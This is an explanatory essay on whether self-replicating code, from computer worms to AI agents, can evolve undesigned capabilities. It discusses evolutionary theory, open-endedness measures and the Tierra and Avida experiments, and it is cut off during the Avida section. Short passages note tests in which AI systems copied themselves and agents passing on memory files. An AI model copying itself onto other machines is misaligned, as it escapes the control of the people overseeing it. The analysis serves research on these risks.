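# Can self-replicating code evolve new capabilities in open networks without human direction?

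## The question, and what evolution requires

Self-replicating code is any program that copies itself. Some of it runs inside sealed simulations that researchers build to study evolution, and some spreads across real machines as computer viruses and worms. In the simulations, copying errors and competition have produced programs that do things no programmer wrote. On real networks, self-replicating code has circulated since the 1970s and changed enormously, but programmers made the changes in the well-understood cases. The open question is whether code that spreads over networks could evolve new capabilities without human direction.

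The answer matters for defence. If a worm can do only what its author wrote, an analyst can take one copy apart, list its functions, and rely on that list for every other copy. If the worm gains functions as it spreads, the list may be wrong for copies on other networks.

### Viruses, worms and their history

A computer virus needs a host. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes a virus as a segment of machine code, then typically 200 to 4,000 bytes long, that copies itself into other programs and runs when they run. A worm is a complete program that travels between machines over a network. According to the *Worm* page from IEEE, the engineers' association, it needs neither a host file nor any action by a user. Worms are therefore the more interesting candidates here, because they can reproduce without anyone opening a file.

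The standard definitions of a computer virus have always allowed its copies to differ from the original. Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal definition in the 1980s, described a program that infects others with a "possibly evolved" version of itself, as quoted in Scientific American. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the phrase "a possibly changed copy of itself" in its glossary entry for *virus*. Neither definition specifies what kind of change, or who or what makes it.

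In the 1940s, before self-replicating programs existed, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how complex a machine must be before its descendants can become more complex than it is. He designed a machine with a constructor, which builds whatever a written description specifies, a copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it, and a controller, which runs the other two in order. Because the copier duplicates the description as it is, an error in the description passes to every later generation.

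A self-replicator can also carry a fourth part that has nothing to do with copying. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains that an error that damages the copying core leaves the offspring sterile, while an error that alters only the extra part gives the offspring a changed function that they pass on. In principle, new abilities can therefore build up in the extra part while the core stays intact. But von Neumann's detailed design, a pattern on a grid of cells with 29 possible states each, is so fragile that almost any disturbance destroys it, and it hardly evolves.

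In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research company BBN, wrote the first worm, Creeper. It moved between mainframe computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and printed a message that OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* gives as "I'M THE CREEPER. CATCH ME IF YOU CAN." Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that copied itself instead of merely moving, and later a second program, Reaper, to delete it. Creeper could have reached 28 machines at most. It gained the ability to reproduce because Tomlinson programmed it to, not because it evolved.

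Farmer and Belin forecast in *Artificial Life* that within fifty to a hundred years, organisms designed by humans would reproduce and evolve into forms different from their initial one.

### The ingredients

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the argument. For programs, the principles are easier to use when regrouped as replication, inherited variation and differences in fitness, where fitness means how many surviving copies a variant leaves compared with its rivals. None of the principles mentions DNA or even life, and Lewontin concluded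 that anything in nature with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

A toy example has all three ingredients. Suppose a program of 100 instructions does nothing but replicate, copying itself into empty memory one instruction per step. Occasionally there is a copying error, and one copy loses ten instructions that did nothing. Its offspring also have 90 instructions because it copies its own code, so the variation is inherited. The shorter program also has higher fitness, because it can copy itself in 90 steps instead of 100 and so reproduces faster.

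If one program of each length starts with unlimited room, after 9,000 steps the long program's line has doubled 90 times and the short program's line 100 times, so short programs outnumber long ones by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one. This happens without anyone choosing the short programs and without any competition for resources. Lewontin notes that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth as long as they divide at different speeds.

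A system can seem to have these ingredients when it doesn't. The International Society for Artificial Life suggests checking for replication by asking whether a mutation could leave the program unable to copy itself. That could happen in the toy example, because the program copies its own copying instructions, but not in many engineering uses of evolution, where outside software does the copying.

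Of evolution's requirements, variation is the scarce one on real networks, because computers copy files almost perfectly. If every copy of a worm is identical, selection cannot favor one over another. Spafford concluded in 1994 that no virus evolved in the usual sense and that "programmers are the only source of change to computer viruses". He also doubted that one ever could, because a virus with the ability to evolve would probably be bigger than the operating system it ran on. His observation about the viruses of his day is solid, but his argument from size is weaker because it assumes that someone must program in the ability to evolve. Lewontin's conditions require only heritable differences that affect reproduction, and a 100-instruction program can meet them. Meeting them doesn't guarantee, however, that ordinary software will survive enough copying errors for anything useful to evolve.

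### Three grades of change

The toy program evolved, but only by getting shorter. Much of the confusion about "evolving" malware comes from using that one word for both minor and major changes, so it helps to distinguish them.

An appearance-only change alters how the code looks but not what it does. For example, each new copy of a polymorphic virus carries a different encryption key, or swaps some instructions for equivalent ones, so that a scanner looking for a fixed pattern of bytes misses it. Spafford declined to count this as evolution because the structure varies at random while the function stays the same. A bigger change recombines the program's existing functions or tunes them to work faster. The biggest and rarest change adds a new function.

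An undesigned capability is an inherited function that the ancestor lacked and that no person wrote or selected for. Each part of this definition has borderline cases.

Two copies of a polymorphic virus can do exactly the same thing but look different. If a scanner's pattern happens to match only one, the other will leave more copies. The two then differ in fitness but not in function, and selection will favour the undetected copy's appearance if its offspring inherit it. Only the appearance has changed, because the surviving program can do nothing that its ancestor couldn't. If evasion by luck counted as a capability, every freshly encrypted copy would count as an evolutionary novelty.

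The line between retuning and a new function is harder to draw, in biology as well as in code. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which strands of RNA copied themselves with the help of an enzyme and produced mutants. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. Without it, both doubled every minute. The mutant's resistance looks like retuning rather than a new ability, because the original could also copy itself in the presence of the chemical, only about half as fast. The resistance would have a much better claim to being a new function if the original had been unable to copy itself there at all.

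Evolution also requires inheritance. Spafford mentions two strains of a Macintosh virus that interacted to form infections unlike either parent. Apparently nobody wrote the combination, which makes it closer to evolution than nearly all other malware of that period. However, the hybrids usually could not reproduce, so the new combination was not passed on. A hybrid that could reproduce would have counted as recombination, or as an undesigned capability if it did something neither parent could do.

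Conversely, hidden code can make an old capability look new. Virus authors can make a program wait for a certain date or file before it acts. Such a virus can spread quietly for a year and then start erasing disks, using instructions its ancestor already carried. Showing that a capability is new requires comparing the code of ancestor and descendant, or at least testing both under the same conditions.

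The same goes for on-the-spot adaptation, in which a running copy adjusts to its surroundings but does not pass the adjustment on. Spafford notes that viruses of the early 1990s could adjust to disk errors or a shortage of storage. Their offspring started from the same instructions and had to adjust again.

AI has made this last distinction less clear. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write prose and working code. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act on a computer, for instance by running commands and reading the results. An agent may keep its instructions and notes in files. If those files are copied along with the agent, the copy inherits what the first agent worked out on the spot.

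Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, tools and code among the things that could pass inherited traits between agents, and they suggest asking of any such system, "Can this system become a lineage?" Copying alone is not enough to show that it can. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves, and say that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

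### What "without human direction" means

In *Evolvable AI*, two biologists and an AI researcher warn that AI could start to evolve (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). They distinguish a breeder setting, where people set the test of success and control which variants reproduce, from an ecosystem setting, where variants copy themselves and their surroundings determine which ones last. The International Society for Artificial Life makes nearly the same distinction between explicit and implicit fitness, and compares explicit fitness to people breeding dogs for fur colour.

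The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, an early sealed world of self-copying programs. He argued that selection by a rule fixed in advance "can never be as creative as natural selection", because the organisms aren't free to find ways of succeeding that the designer never thought of. This is more a conviction than a result, but it explains why improvement under a breeder's test is only weak evidence about how programs would evolve without a breeder.

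Whether a system is sealed or on an open network does not determine whether it is a breeder setting or an ecosystem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives examples in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Tierra runs in a sandbox, but it counts as an ecosystem because its programs compete for memory and processor time without anyone picking winners. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system in which a language model rewrites coding agents generation after generation, is often described as open-ended. But Boudry classes it with the breeders, because an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its score on two sets of coding problems that people chose.

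Unlike evolution in an ecosystem, breeding is under human direction even when many people do it. Boudry points out that medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless separate decisions, many of them unconscious. By the same reasoning, malware that hundreds of criminals copy and edit for their own purposes is under human direction, however messy the result. In *The Selfish Machine*, Friederich and Boudry (2025) treat the difference as a matter of degree, with a process being less Darwinian the more it is driven by foresight and intelligent choice.

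Selection pressure from defenders is harder to classify. Antivirus software deletes the copies it detects, so the ones it misses leave more descendants. People created that pressure, but it belongs with the ecosystem setting because they did not want its outcome and do not control which copies reproduce. Similarly, a hospital's use of antibiotics favors resistant bacteria, but the hospital does not breed them deliberately, as a farmer breeds sheep.

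The question sets two separate conditions, an open network and no human direction, and most of the available evidence meets only one of them. Tierra did not run on an open network, and malware that programmers keep rewriting is under human direction. Making progress on the question therefore requires several kinds of evidence.

Researchers can use theory to work out what a population of programs would need to keep producing novelty, but not whether the internet provides it. Digital evolution platforms are sealed software worlds, such as Tierra and its successor Avida. Experiments on them can show that new functions arise without a programmer, because researchers can save every ancestor and trace each mutation. But these platforms use simplified languages, which their designers often chose because programs written in them survive random changes. Other experiments start from random code to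 test whether replication can begin without a designed ancestor.

To find out how far any of this carries over, researchers have to mutate ordinary software and count how often it still works. Malware records are the main evidence covering decades of activity on open networks, but analysts see scattered samples rather than parents and offspring, and a programmer's edit can look a lot like a mutation. Experiments can show whether language models produce better variation than random mutation does. Tests of AI agents can show whether an agent can copy itself onto another machine, which would demonstrate replication but not inherited variation or selection.

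## Theory: the conditions for evolution that does not level off

Replication, inherited variation and differences in fitness are enough to start evolution, but not to keep it going. In the toy example of the 100-instruction program, shorter versions keep taking over until the program cannot lose another instruction and still copy itself. From then on every mutation is useless or harmful, and the population stops improving.

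*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) describes how a population stops adapting if its individuals don't interact and the rules for who reproduces and how offspring vary stay fixed. The population reaches a local optimum (a design that no available mutation improves) and stays there. Better ways of mutating can carry it to a higher optimum, but it will stop there too. For adaptation to continue, what counts as success has to keep changing. That can happen when organisms alter their surroundings, or in an arms race, where each side's improvement makes the other side's old design less fit.

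Open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of adaptation instead of levelling off. According to *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018), variation, heredity and selection are sufficient for a limited type of evolution, but the open-ended type also requires fission, fusion and cooperation.

Open-endedness is a much higher standard than an undesigned capability because it concerns how far evolution can go. A population of worms that gained one harmful function its author never wrote, then stalled forever, would meet only the lower standard. A system that fails every test of open-endedness could still surprise the people defending against it a few times.

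### What counts as open-ended

Researchers do not agree on how to define open-ended evolution. Some require only a continual supply of new forms, while others also require complexity to grow without a preset limit, as López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*. A workshop in York listed both ongoing adaptive novelty and ongoing growth of complexity. Later workshops merged the two into one category, called "Tokyo type 1" in Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*. Those workshops gave separate categories to major transitions, such as the step from single cells to multicellular bodies, and to evolution that improves the ability to evolve.

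Evolution can produce endless novelty without increasing complexity, because a population might lose old adaptations as fast as it gains new ones. One counterargument is that only a finite number of designs exist at any level of complexity, so endless novelty must eventually bring more complex ones. But this could take a very long time. If each of a program's 100 instructions comes from a set of 32, there are 32¹⁰⁰ possible programs, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Taylor argues that evolution could not visit all the useful designs in spaces of this kind within the lifetime of the universe, so a finite space can be open-ended for practical purposes.

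Taylor sorts novelty into three kinds, building on earlier work by Banzhaf and colleagues. Exploratory novelty recombines or adjusts known parts, as when a simulated creature evolves longer legs. Expansive novelty adds a new instance of a known concept, such as walking in a world where creatures had only slithered. Transformational novelty needs a new concept, such as flight in a world where everything had moved along the ground.

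For self-replicating code, copying faster would be an exploratory change. Spreading through a kind of service that no ancestor could use would be an expansive change, and reproducing for the first time by borrowing another program's copying instructions would be a transformational one. Exploratory changes mostly adjust abilities the code already has, so a capability that nobody designed will usually come from an expansive or transformational change.

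These labels depend on what the observer already has a concept for. Banzhaf and colleagues update the observer's model after each novelty, so the second major transition in a run is no longer transformational. Taylor keeps the model from the start of the run, so the second transition still counts as transformational. Taylor also counts endless exploratory novelty as a form of open-endedness, while Banzhaf and colleagues do not. They could therefore agree on what happened in a run but disagree on whether it was open-ended.

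### Four proposed conditions

In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) proposed four conditions that any open-ended world has to meet, but left open whether the four are also sufficient.

One condition is that individuals must meet a non-trivial requirement to reproduce. On Earth, an organism has to build and maintain working reproductive machinery, and a lineage that loses it dies out. This requirement keeps a population from decaying into trivial forms. It also means that evolution has to start with an individual that already meets it, and obtaining one is a hard problem.

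New kinds of individual must create new ways for others to meet the minimum requirement for reproducing. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before trees. Soros and Stanley argue that evolution itself has to create these opportunities, because no human designer could think up an endless series of tasks.

Individuals must decide where and with what they interact. Otherwise the designer would have to match each individual to its best opportunity, including opportunities that did not exist when the run began.

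The way a world encodes its individuals must not limit their size or complexity. Memory will always run out eventually, but the encoding should not be what stops growth.

Soros and Stanley deliberately left out ranking individuals by fitness. They worry that ranking blocks paths that look unpromising at first, because nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will lead to others.

Chromaria is a two-dimensional world of coloured creatures, built to test these conditions. Each creature starts at the centre, moves under the control of a neural network with up to 30,448 connections, and gets one attempt to plant itself. The attempt succeeds if the colours under the creature's sensors roughly match its own. A successful creature can reproduce, and its body stays in the world permanently, so later creatures can plant themselves on its colours.

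The 2014 experiment tested only whether creatures have to create new opportunities for each other. Soros and Stanley made some populations unable to sense other creatures, which left them only the background and coloured borders present at the start. For each of two ancestors, they ran five normal and five altered worlds for 50,000 reproductions. All ten normal populations, and none of the altered ones, spread into new places and colours. The variance in the creatures' paths averaged 1,273 in normal runs against 380 in altered runs for one ancestor, and 1,579 against 625 for the other.

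This result follows partly from the experiment's design, because creatures that cannot see each other have nowhere new to plant. Observing 50,000 reproductions also cannot show that the normal worlds would never level off.

A follow-up, *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016), varied the height of the bar and found that it affected the outcome. The paper contrasts orderly divergence with what happened when the bar was extremely strict or completely relaxed. *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, 2018) reported further controlled tests. In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues describe these tests as strong evidence that Chromaria needs the bar, the new openings and the choice over interactions even to keep producing change and novelty. They do not list the ceiling on complexity among the conditions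 tested. All of this evidence comes from one simulated world, built by the people who proposed the conditions.

### Measuring it

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) measures adaptation by how long a system's components last. An observer first chooses what counts as a component, such as a gene, a whole genome or a species. Each component has a counter, aᵢ(t), which equals the number of time steps it has existed so far and drops to zero if it dies out. The system's total activity is the sum of these counters, A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t).

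A component can also last through luck. To allow for this, the researchers ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. The shadow has the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but chance alone decides which individuals reproduce and die. Channon's version subtracts the shadow from the real run one component at a time. Suppose an observer follows four variants of a program for five hours:

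| Variant | Hours present | Activity at hour 5 | Hours present in the shadow | Adaptive activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 5 | 5 | 1 to 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 to 5 | 3 | 3 only | 2 |
| C | 2 and 3 | 0 (extinct) | 2 and 3 | 0 |
| D | 5 only | 1 | 5 only | 0 |

Total activity at hour 5 is 9 across three surviving variants, but only 2 after the subtraction. Variant A has lasted longest, but it would have lasted as long by chance, so B is the only variant with evidence of an advantage.

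Bedau and colleagues use long-run trends to sort systems into three classes, with no adaptive activity, bounded activity or unbounded activity. They call a quantity f(t) unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by t, approaches a limit above zero as t grows. A quantity that grows logarithmically therefore counts as bounded, even though it never stops growing.

They applied these measures to two fossil data sets, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. In both, diversity kept rising and new adaptive activity kept appearing, which put the fossil record in the unbounded class. They then tested Echo, a simulation by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Echo did not reach that class at any setting they tried. With mutation rates near zero or near the maximum, it did no better than its shadow. At intermediate rates, with frequent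 interactions and a substantial tax on resources, it produced new adaptations, but its diversity stayed bounded.

The comparison somewhat favors the fossils. Bedau and colleagues did not use a neutral shadow for the fossil data, because they took a family's presence in the record as good evidence that it was well adapted. More recent fossils are also easier to find, which exaggerates growth in diversity.

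According to Channon, the only self-contained artificial system that has reached the unbounded class after the shadow correction is Channon's own Geb, a world of agents with evolving neural networks. But the complexity of Geb's agents grows only with the logarithm of the limits on population and brain size. Channon extrapolates that a population of 6.4 quadrillion would produce individuals with about 53 active genes, whereas the nematode *C. elegans* has roughly 20,000. So a system can pass the test even if its progress is too slow to matter.

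In a more recent test, the correction changed most of the results. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) ran 20 simulations, each 2 million steps long, of a world where agents eat each other and clone themselves. Total activity looked unbounded in 8 runs, bounded in 4 and unclear in 8. After they subtracted the shadow, all 20 runs were bounded and new adaptive activity was almost always zero. They judged the curves by eye. They also counted only genes as components, and counting species in the same world might give a different result.

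Dolson and colleagues point out a deeper problem with the statistics. A component that natural selection preserves unchanged will accumulate activity forever, even if nothing new evolves. Channon responded by using the median component instead of the mean, but the test could still give a misleading result if just over half the components in a population never change.

The MODES toolbox instead measures four things separately: change, novelty, complexity and ecology, meaning the diversity of coexisting types. It filters out noise by keeping only components whose descendants persist for many generations, and it treats open-endedness as a matter of degree. Channon objects that components can still persist by luck, which a shadow is meant to control for. López-Díaz and colleagues add that some of the MODES measures make sense only in Avida. Dolson and colleagues think the measures could be applied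 much more widely, including to a laboratory experiment in which 12 populations of *E. coli* have evolved for more than 60,000 generations. Those bacteria are still becoming fitter, and in some populations new types have arisen that feed on what others produce, which is the kind of opening that Soros and Stanley's theory requires.

None of these scores can be determined from the variety of code alone. Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026), in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, studied a grid in which every living cell runs its own small neural network, and networks spread by copying themselves with mutations into neighbouring cells. Settings that increased the diversity of the cells' visible states reduced the diversity of their networks, and vice versa. A count of distinct malware files could also mislead, since many may differ only in appearance.

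### Formal results and their limits

A sealed, deterministic computer with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so it must revisit one within 2ⁿ steps and repeat itself from then on. This takes at most 8 steps with 3 bits, but it could take far longer than the age of the universe with an ordinary computer's memory.

Adams and colleagues used this fact to define unbounded evolution, and *PEPA* (2026) restates their definition. Part of a system shows unbounded evolution if its states or its rules go longer without repeating than they could in an equivalent isolated system, so input from outside is essential. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about intelligent systems. Since every physical system is finite, an unlimited supply of novelty would have to come from outside any single system.

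Both results seem to favour open networks over sealed simulations, but not repeating is a weak requirement, since a program could meet it by copying random noise from its surroundings. López-Díaz and colleagues propose a score that is zero both for pure noise and for a system that settles into one cycle, and that rises when a system keeps moving between several lasting patterns. They tried it on simulated networks of 100 on-off switches. Networks with fixed rules scored close to zero, and those with randomly mutating rules scored consistently poorly. Some rules that depended on context did much better, though which ones did so varied with how the switches were connected. These networks do not reproduce or compete, so the result hints at what sustains novelty but does not test evolution.

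The strongest formal claim is that open-ended evolution requires undecidability. López-Díaz and colleagues cite a proof of this for systems with infinitely many possible states that never fall into a cycle. A question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer every case of it correctly. The standard example is whether a given program will ever finish running. If the proof applies, no method can always predict which adaptations an open-ended system will produce.

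The proof has limited practical consequences for defenders, because real networks are finite and an analyst who wants to know whether a particular worm can erase disks does not need a method that works for every possible program. The proof also shows that undecidability is necessary for evolution that does not level off, but does not show that it is sufficient. General-purpose programming languages already have this property if memory is unlimited, yet Tierra's populations of programs still levelled off.

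*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) is more useful for judging an environment. It calls an environment open-ended if continued improvement there requires new information at a rate that does not fall to zero. Unlimited rewards are not enough to meet this definition. For example, a worm could gain a lot by infecting a billion identical machines, but it would have nothing new to learn after the first one.

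### How an open network compares

Taylor suggested in 2018 that artificial evolution could enlarge its space of possibilities by giving programs access to the internet, for example by letting trading agents find new sources of data. Earlier, Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, had traced the levelling off of simulations to features such as small populations, inert environments and a fixed menu of interactions. The internet is larger and more varied than any of those simulations. Applied to a worm on an open network, the theory gives these verdicts, which are inferences and not measurements:

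| Requirement | Situation on an open network | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Non-trivial bar for reproducing | A worm must reach another machine, run there and copy itself | Met |
| New variants create new openings | Defences and other software change, but mostly because people change them | Disputed |
| Choice over interactions | The worm's code selects targets, often by a simple fixed rule | Partly met |
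| No fixed ceiling on complexity | Machines can store programs far larger than early worms | Met |
| Varied, changing surroundings | Networks contain many kinds of machine, service and defence | Met |
| Competition for limited resources | Copies compete for machines and processor time, but not for building material | Disputed |
| Steady inherited variation | Computers copy files almost perfectly | Not met |

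Self-replicating code clearly has to meet a minimum requirement to reproduce, but that requirement may be too strict. A variant that almost manages to run on a new kind of machine leaves no more copies there than one that fails completely, so selection does not favor partial progress unless it is useful for something else. Biology often overcomes this problem through exaptation, in which a structure that evolved for one use turns out to serve another. Taylor notes that most computational worlds offer little chance of this because their components have too few different properties. Software does have one advantage as a building material, since subroutines can be combined to do things that none of them does alone.

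Whether networks supply new openings depends on whether openings made by people count. Soros and Stanley wanted evolution to generate them because no designer could plan an endless series. On the internet nobody has to plan one, since programmers keep releasing new software for their own reasons. Channon, however, distinguishes systems that include ongoing human activity, such as internet traffic and the global economy, from self-contained ones. Bedau and colleagues speculated in 1998 that unbounded evolution might be detectable in internet traffic. If someone detected it there, the most likely explanation would be human inventiveness.

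Human-made openings should still count for a worm, just as pressure from antivirus software does, because the people who make them are not breeding worms. The more serious doubt is whether new worms create openings for other worms. A defender who repairs a flaw in response to a worm usually closes one route without opening another.

Taylor raised the dispute over resources in a 2014 chapter. Programs in Tierra and Avida compete for memory and processor time, but they need no raw material to make offspring. They never have to take another program apart, so no food chains form and the loss of one type matters little to the rest. Files on a network can also be copied without using up material. A worm may push a rival off a machine, but it does not need the rival as a predator needs prey, so there is less pressure to evolve ever better attack and defence.

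The lack of variation is a more basic obstacle than any of these. Soros and Stanley say that their conditions matter only in a world already suited to evolution, which requires, among other things, a good genetic representation. Machine code for ordinary computers was not designed for that purpose.

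## Experiments with programs built to evolve

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Thomas Ray (1991) called the machine languages of real computers "brittle", because almost none of the possible programs in them work, and a random change to a working one almost always breaks it. He doubted that such languages could support much evolution, so he built Tierra with its own language, which runs on a virtual computer, meaning one simulated by another computer.

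The virtual computer was also a safety measure. Ray worried that programs evolving in real machine code could turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. Inside Tierra, an evolved program is only data and is no more dangerous than a word-processor file.

### How Tierra works

Tierra's language has 32 instructions, none of which contain numbers, so a program that needs a number has to build it by flipping and shifting bits. Some ordinary machine languages have just as few operations, but their instructions contain numbers, such as the address to jump to. Each different number makes a different instruction, and nearly all of these are wrong for any given purpose. Ray calculated that some versions of Redcode, the language of the programming game Core Wars, have ten operations but about 10¹¹ instructions when counted this way.

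Programs in Tierra also jump by template instead of by address. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when run and serve as the 0s and 1s of short patterns called templates. A jump instruction followed by 0001 sends the program to the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern. If the program gains an instruction between the jump and its target, the jump still finds the template, whereas a numeric address would point to the wrong place.

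Ray began each run with a memory of 60,000 instructions, called the soup, and one handwritten program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. The ancestor does nothing except reproduce. It finds the templates that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of memory of that size. Its copy procedure then copies its code into the block one instruction at a time. Finally it divides, which gives the new program a processor of its own, and starts on the next copy. The first copy takes 839 steps.

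Programs get processor time in short turns, whose length the experimenter sets. Equal turns favour short programs, while turns proportional to program length favour neither short nor long ones. Once the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper deletes programs to make room. It generally deletes the oldest first, but programs move closer to deletion when their instructions cause errors.

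Ray designed Tierra to produce the inherited variation that file copying on real computers lacks. It flips random bits throughout the soup and in instructions as programs copy them, and it occasionally runs an instruction wrongly, for example by adding two instead of one. Ray usually set the copying error rate at one flipped bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At those rates, between about one in 31 and one in 12 copies of the ancestor contain an error.

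A program cannot write to another program's block of memory, but it can read and run the other's code. Ray's design allowed this, but he wrote no program that used this ability.

### What evolved in Tierra

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. A single flipped bit in the ancestor can produce one. The flip changes the template that marks the start of the copy procedure into the one that marks the end of the program, so the mutant measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only the first 45 into its offspring.

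The offspring is a parasite: it has no copy procedure, so it cannot reproduce alone. But when it calls for one, the search extends into neighbouring programs, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away. If there is a copy procedure within that range, the parasite runs it and reproduces. This does not directly harm the host, but the host now has a shorter competitor. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are out of range of a copy procedure and die, and the hosts recover.

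Ray recorded a series of further types:

| Program | Length in instructions | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copy procedure |
| Resistant host | 79 | Outlasted the 45-instruction parasite |
| Later parasite | 51 | Persisted alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Made a parasite's processor copy the hyper-parasite |
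| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Reproduced only next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Captured control as it passed between social programs |

Ray tested the resistance by putting programs together in a fresh soup. The 45-instruction parasite could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely, but when placed between two resistant programs, it reproduced a little and then died out. The 51-instruction parasite is a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin replacing a single instruction. It coexisted with the resistant host, although 14 other 51-instruction programs had failed to invade. Because Ray compared ancestors and descendants under the same conditions, these results are good evidence that the abilities were new.

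The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the hyper-parasite's code measures its own location and length again and leaves those values in the parasite's processor. Control never returns to the parasite's code, and its processor copies the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

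Taking over another program's processor is the clearest example in Tierra of a capability that nobody designed. The ancestor couldn't do it, and Ray neither wrote it nor set a reward for it. The original parasite is a more doubtful example, because it arose by losing code and depends on a search feature that Ray built in. Ray expected neither, and told Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, that "Innovation was the surprising thing".

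The computer scientist Lance Williams objected that programs which reproduce by copying themselves had evolved only "degenerate" methods of replication. That description fits the parasites, but it fits less well with a run in which programs lost the template marking their end. Those programs instead found a template in their middle, calculated half their length, and doubled it.

Another counterexample comes from a run of 15 billion instructions, which Ray describes in *an intricate adaptation*. The ancestor copies one instruction each time through its copying loop, then spends more steps updating a counter and checking whether it has finished. A program from the end of the run copied three instructions per pass, a technique programmers call loop unrolling. According to Ray's *Evolutionary Optimization*, this reduced the number of steps per copied instruction from ten to six. This is still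 retuning rather than a new function, since the program could already copy itself, but the evolved loop is more intricate than the one Ray wrote.

### How Tierra levelled off

In runs that favoured short programs, the programs shrank quickly to a minimum length and then got no shorter, however long Ray let the run continue. The shortest self-copying program had 22 instructions and reproduced in 146 steps, nearly six times as fast as the ancestor. Some runs stopped at 27 or 30 instructions, even though 22 was possible, so they had probably reached local optima. Programs shrank fastest when one in four mutated each generation, but when half or all of them mutated, the population often died out.

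When longer programs got proportionally more running time, programs stayed about 80 instructions long until each population had executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Within another one or two million, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. Two of these populations later died out. Ray had kept the mutation rate constant as the programs grew, so longer programs had more errors per copy, and eventually perhaps none could reproduce accurately.

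Programs could grow longer without becoming more complex. Standish (2003), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, estimated a program's complexity by working out how much of its code could change without affecting how it interacted with others. In a run of 6 billion instructions, program length grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity showed no sign of increasing. By the simplest of the paper's measures, 62 of the ancestor's 80 instructions mattered, compared with only 28 in a 397-instruction program from the second half of the run.

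In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish then looked for a better setting between favouring short programs and ignoring length. At the best setting, a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor appeared within the first 50 million instructions, but after 4.1 billion instructions only simple programs arose. When length carried no penalty, one program grew to fill more than half the memory, which left no room for a copy, and the run ended.

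Standish also tried adding information from outside Tierra, which some formal definitions of unbounded evolution require. Tierra normally calculates its random numbers with a short algorithm, and Standish replaced them with randomness gathered from the computer's hardware. The programs seemed to become slightly more complex, but Standish thought the difference was unlikely to be statistically significant.

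Ray responded to the levelling off by putting Tierra on networked computers, where the environment would be more varied. Avida's developers instead gave their programs tasks.

### Avida and the hardest function

Each program in Avida runs in its own protected memory, so it cannot run a neighbour's code, and parasites like Tierra's cannot arise. Programs can earn extra processor time by performing logic functions on numbers that the platform supplies. Standish criticised this arrangement in *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* (1999), arguing that the programs do not interact directly and that evolution stagnates without a task imposed from outside. Avida falls between what Müller and colleagues call a breeder setting and an ecosystem, because the programs copy themselves and compete for space, but people decide which abilities make them faster.

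In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how evolution can produce a function that needs many instructions working together. The hardest of their nine functions was EQU ("equals"), which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. For the four-bit strings 1100 and 1010, the output would be 1001.

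Avida's language has 26 instructions, but only one, nand, performs logic. It outputs a 0 where both bits are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five nand operations, plus other instructions to move the numbers around. The shortest version the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

Each population started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could replicate but could perform none of the functions. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 35 of them blank filler. When it replicated, its offspring had 0.225 mutations on average. The populations lived on a grid, where each offspring replaced a neighbour or its own parent. The runs lasted the equivalent of almost 16,000 ancestral generations.

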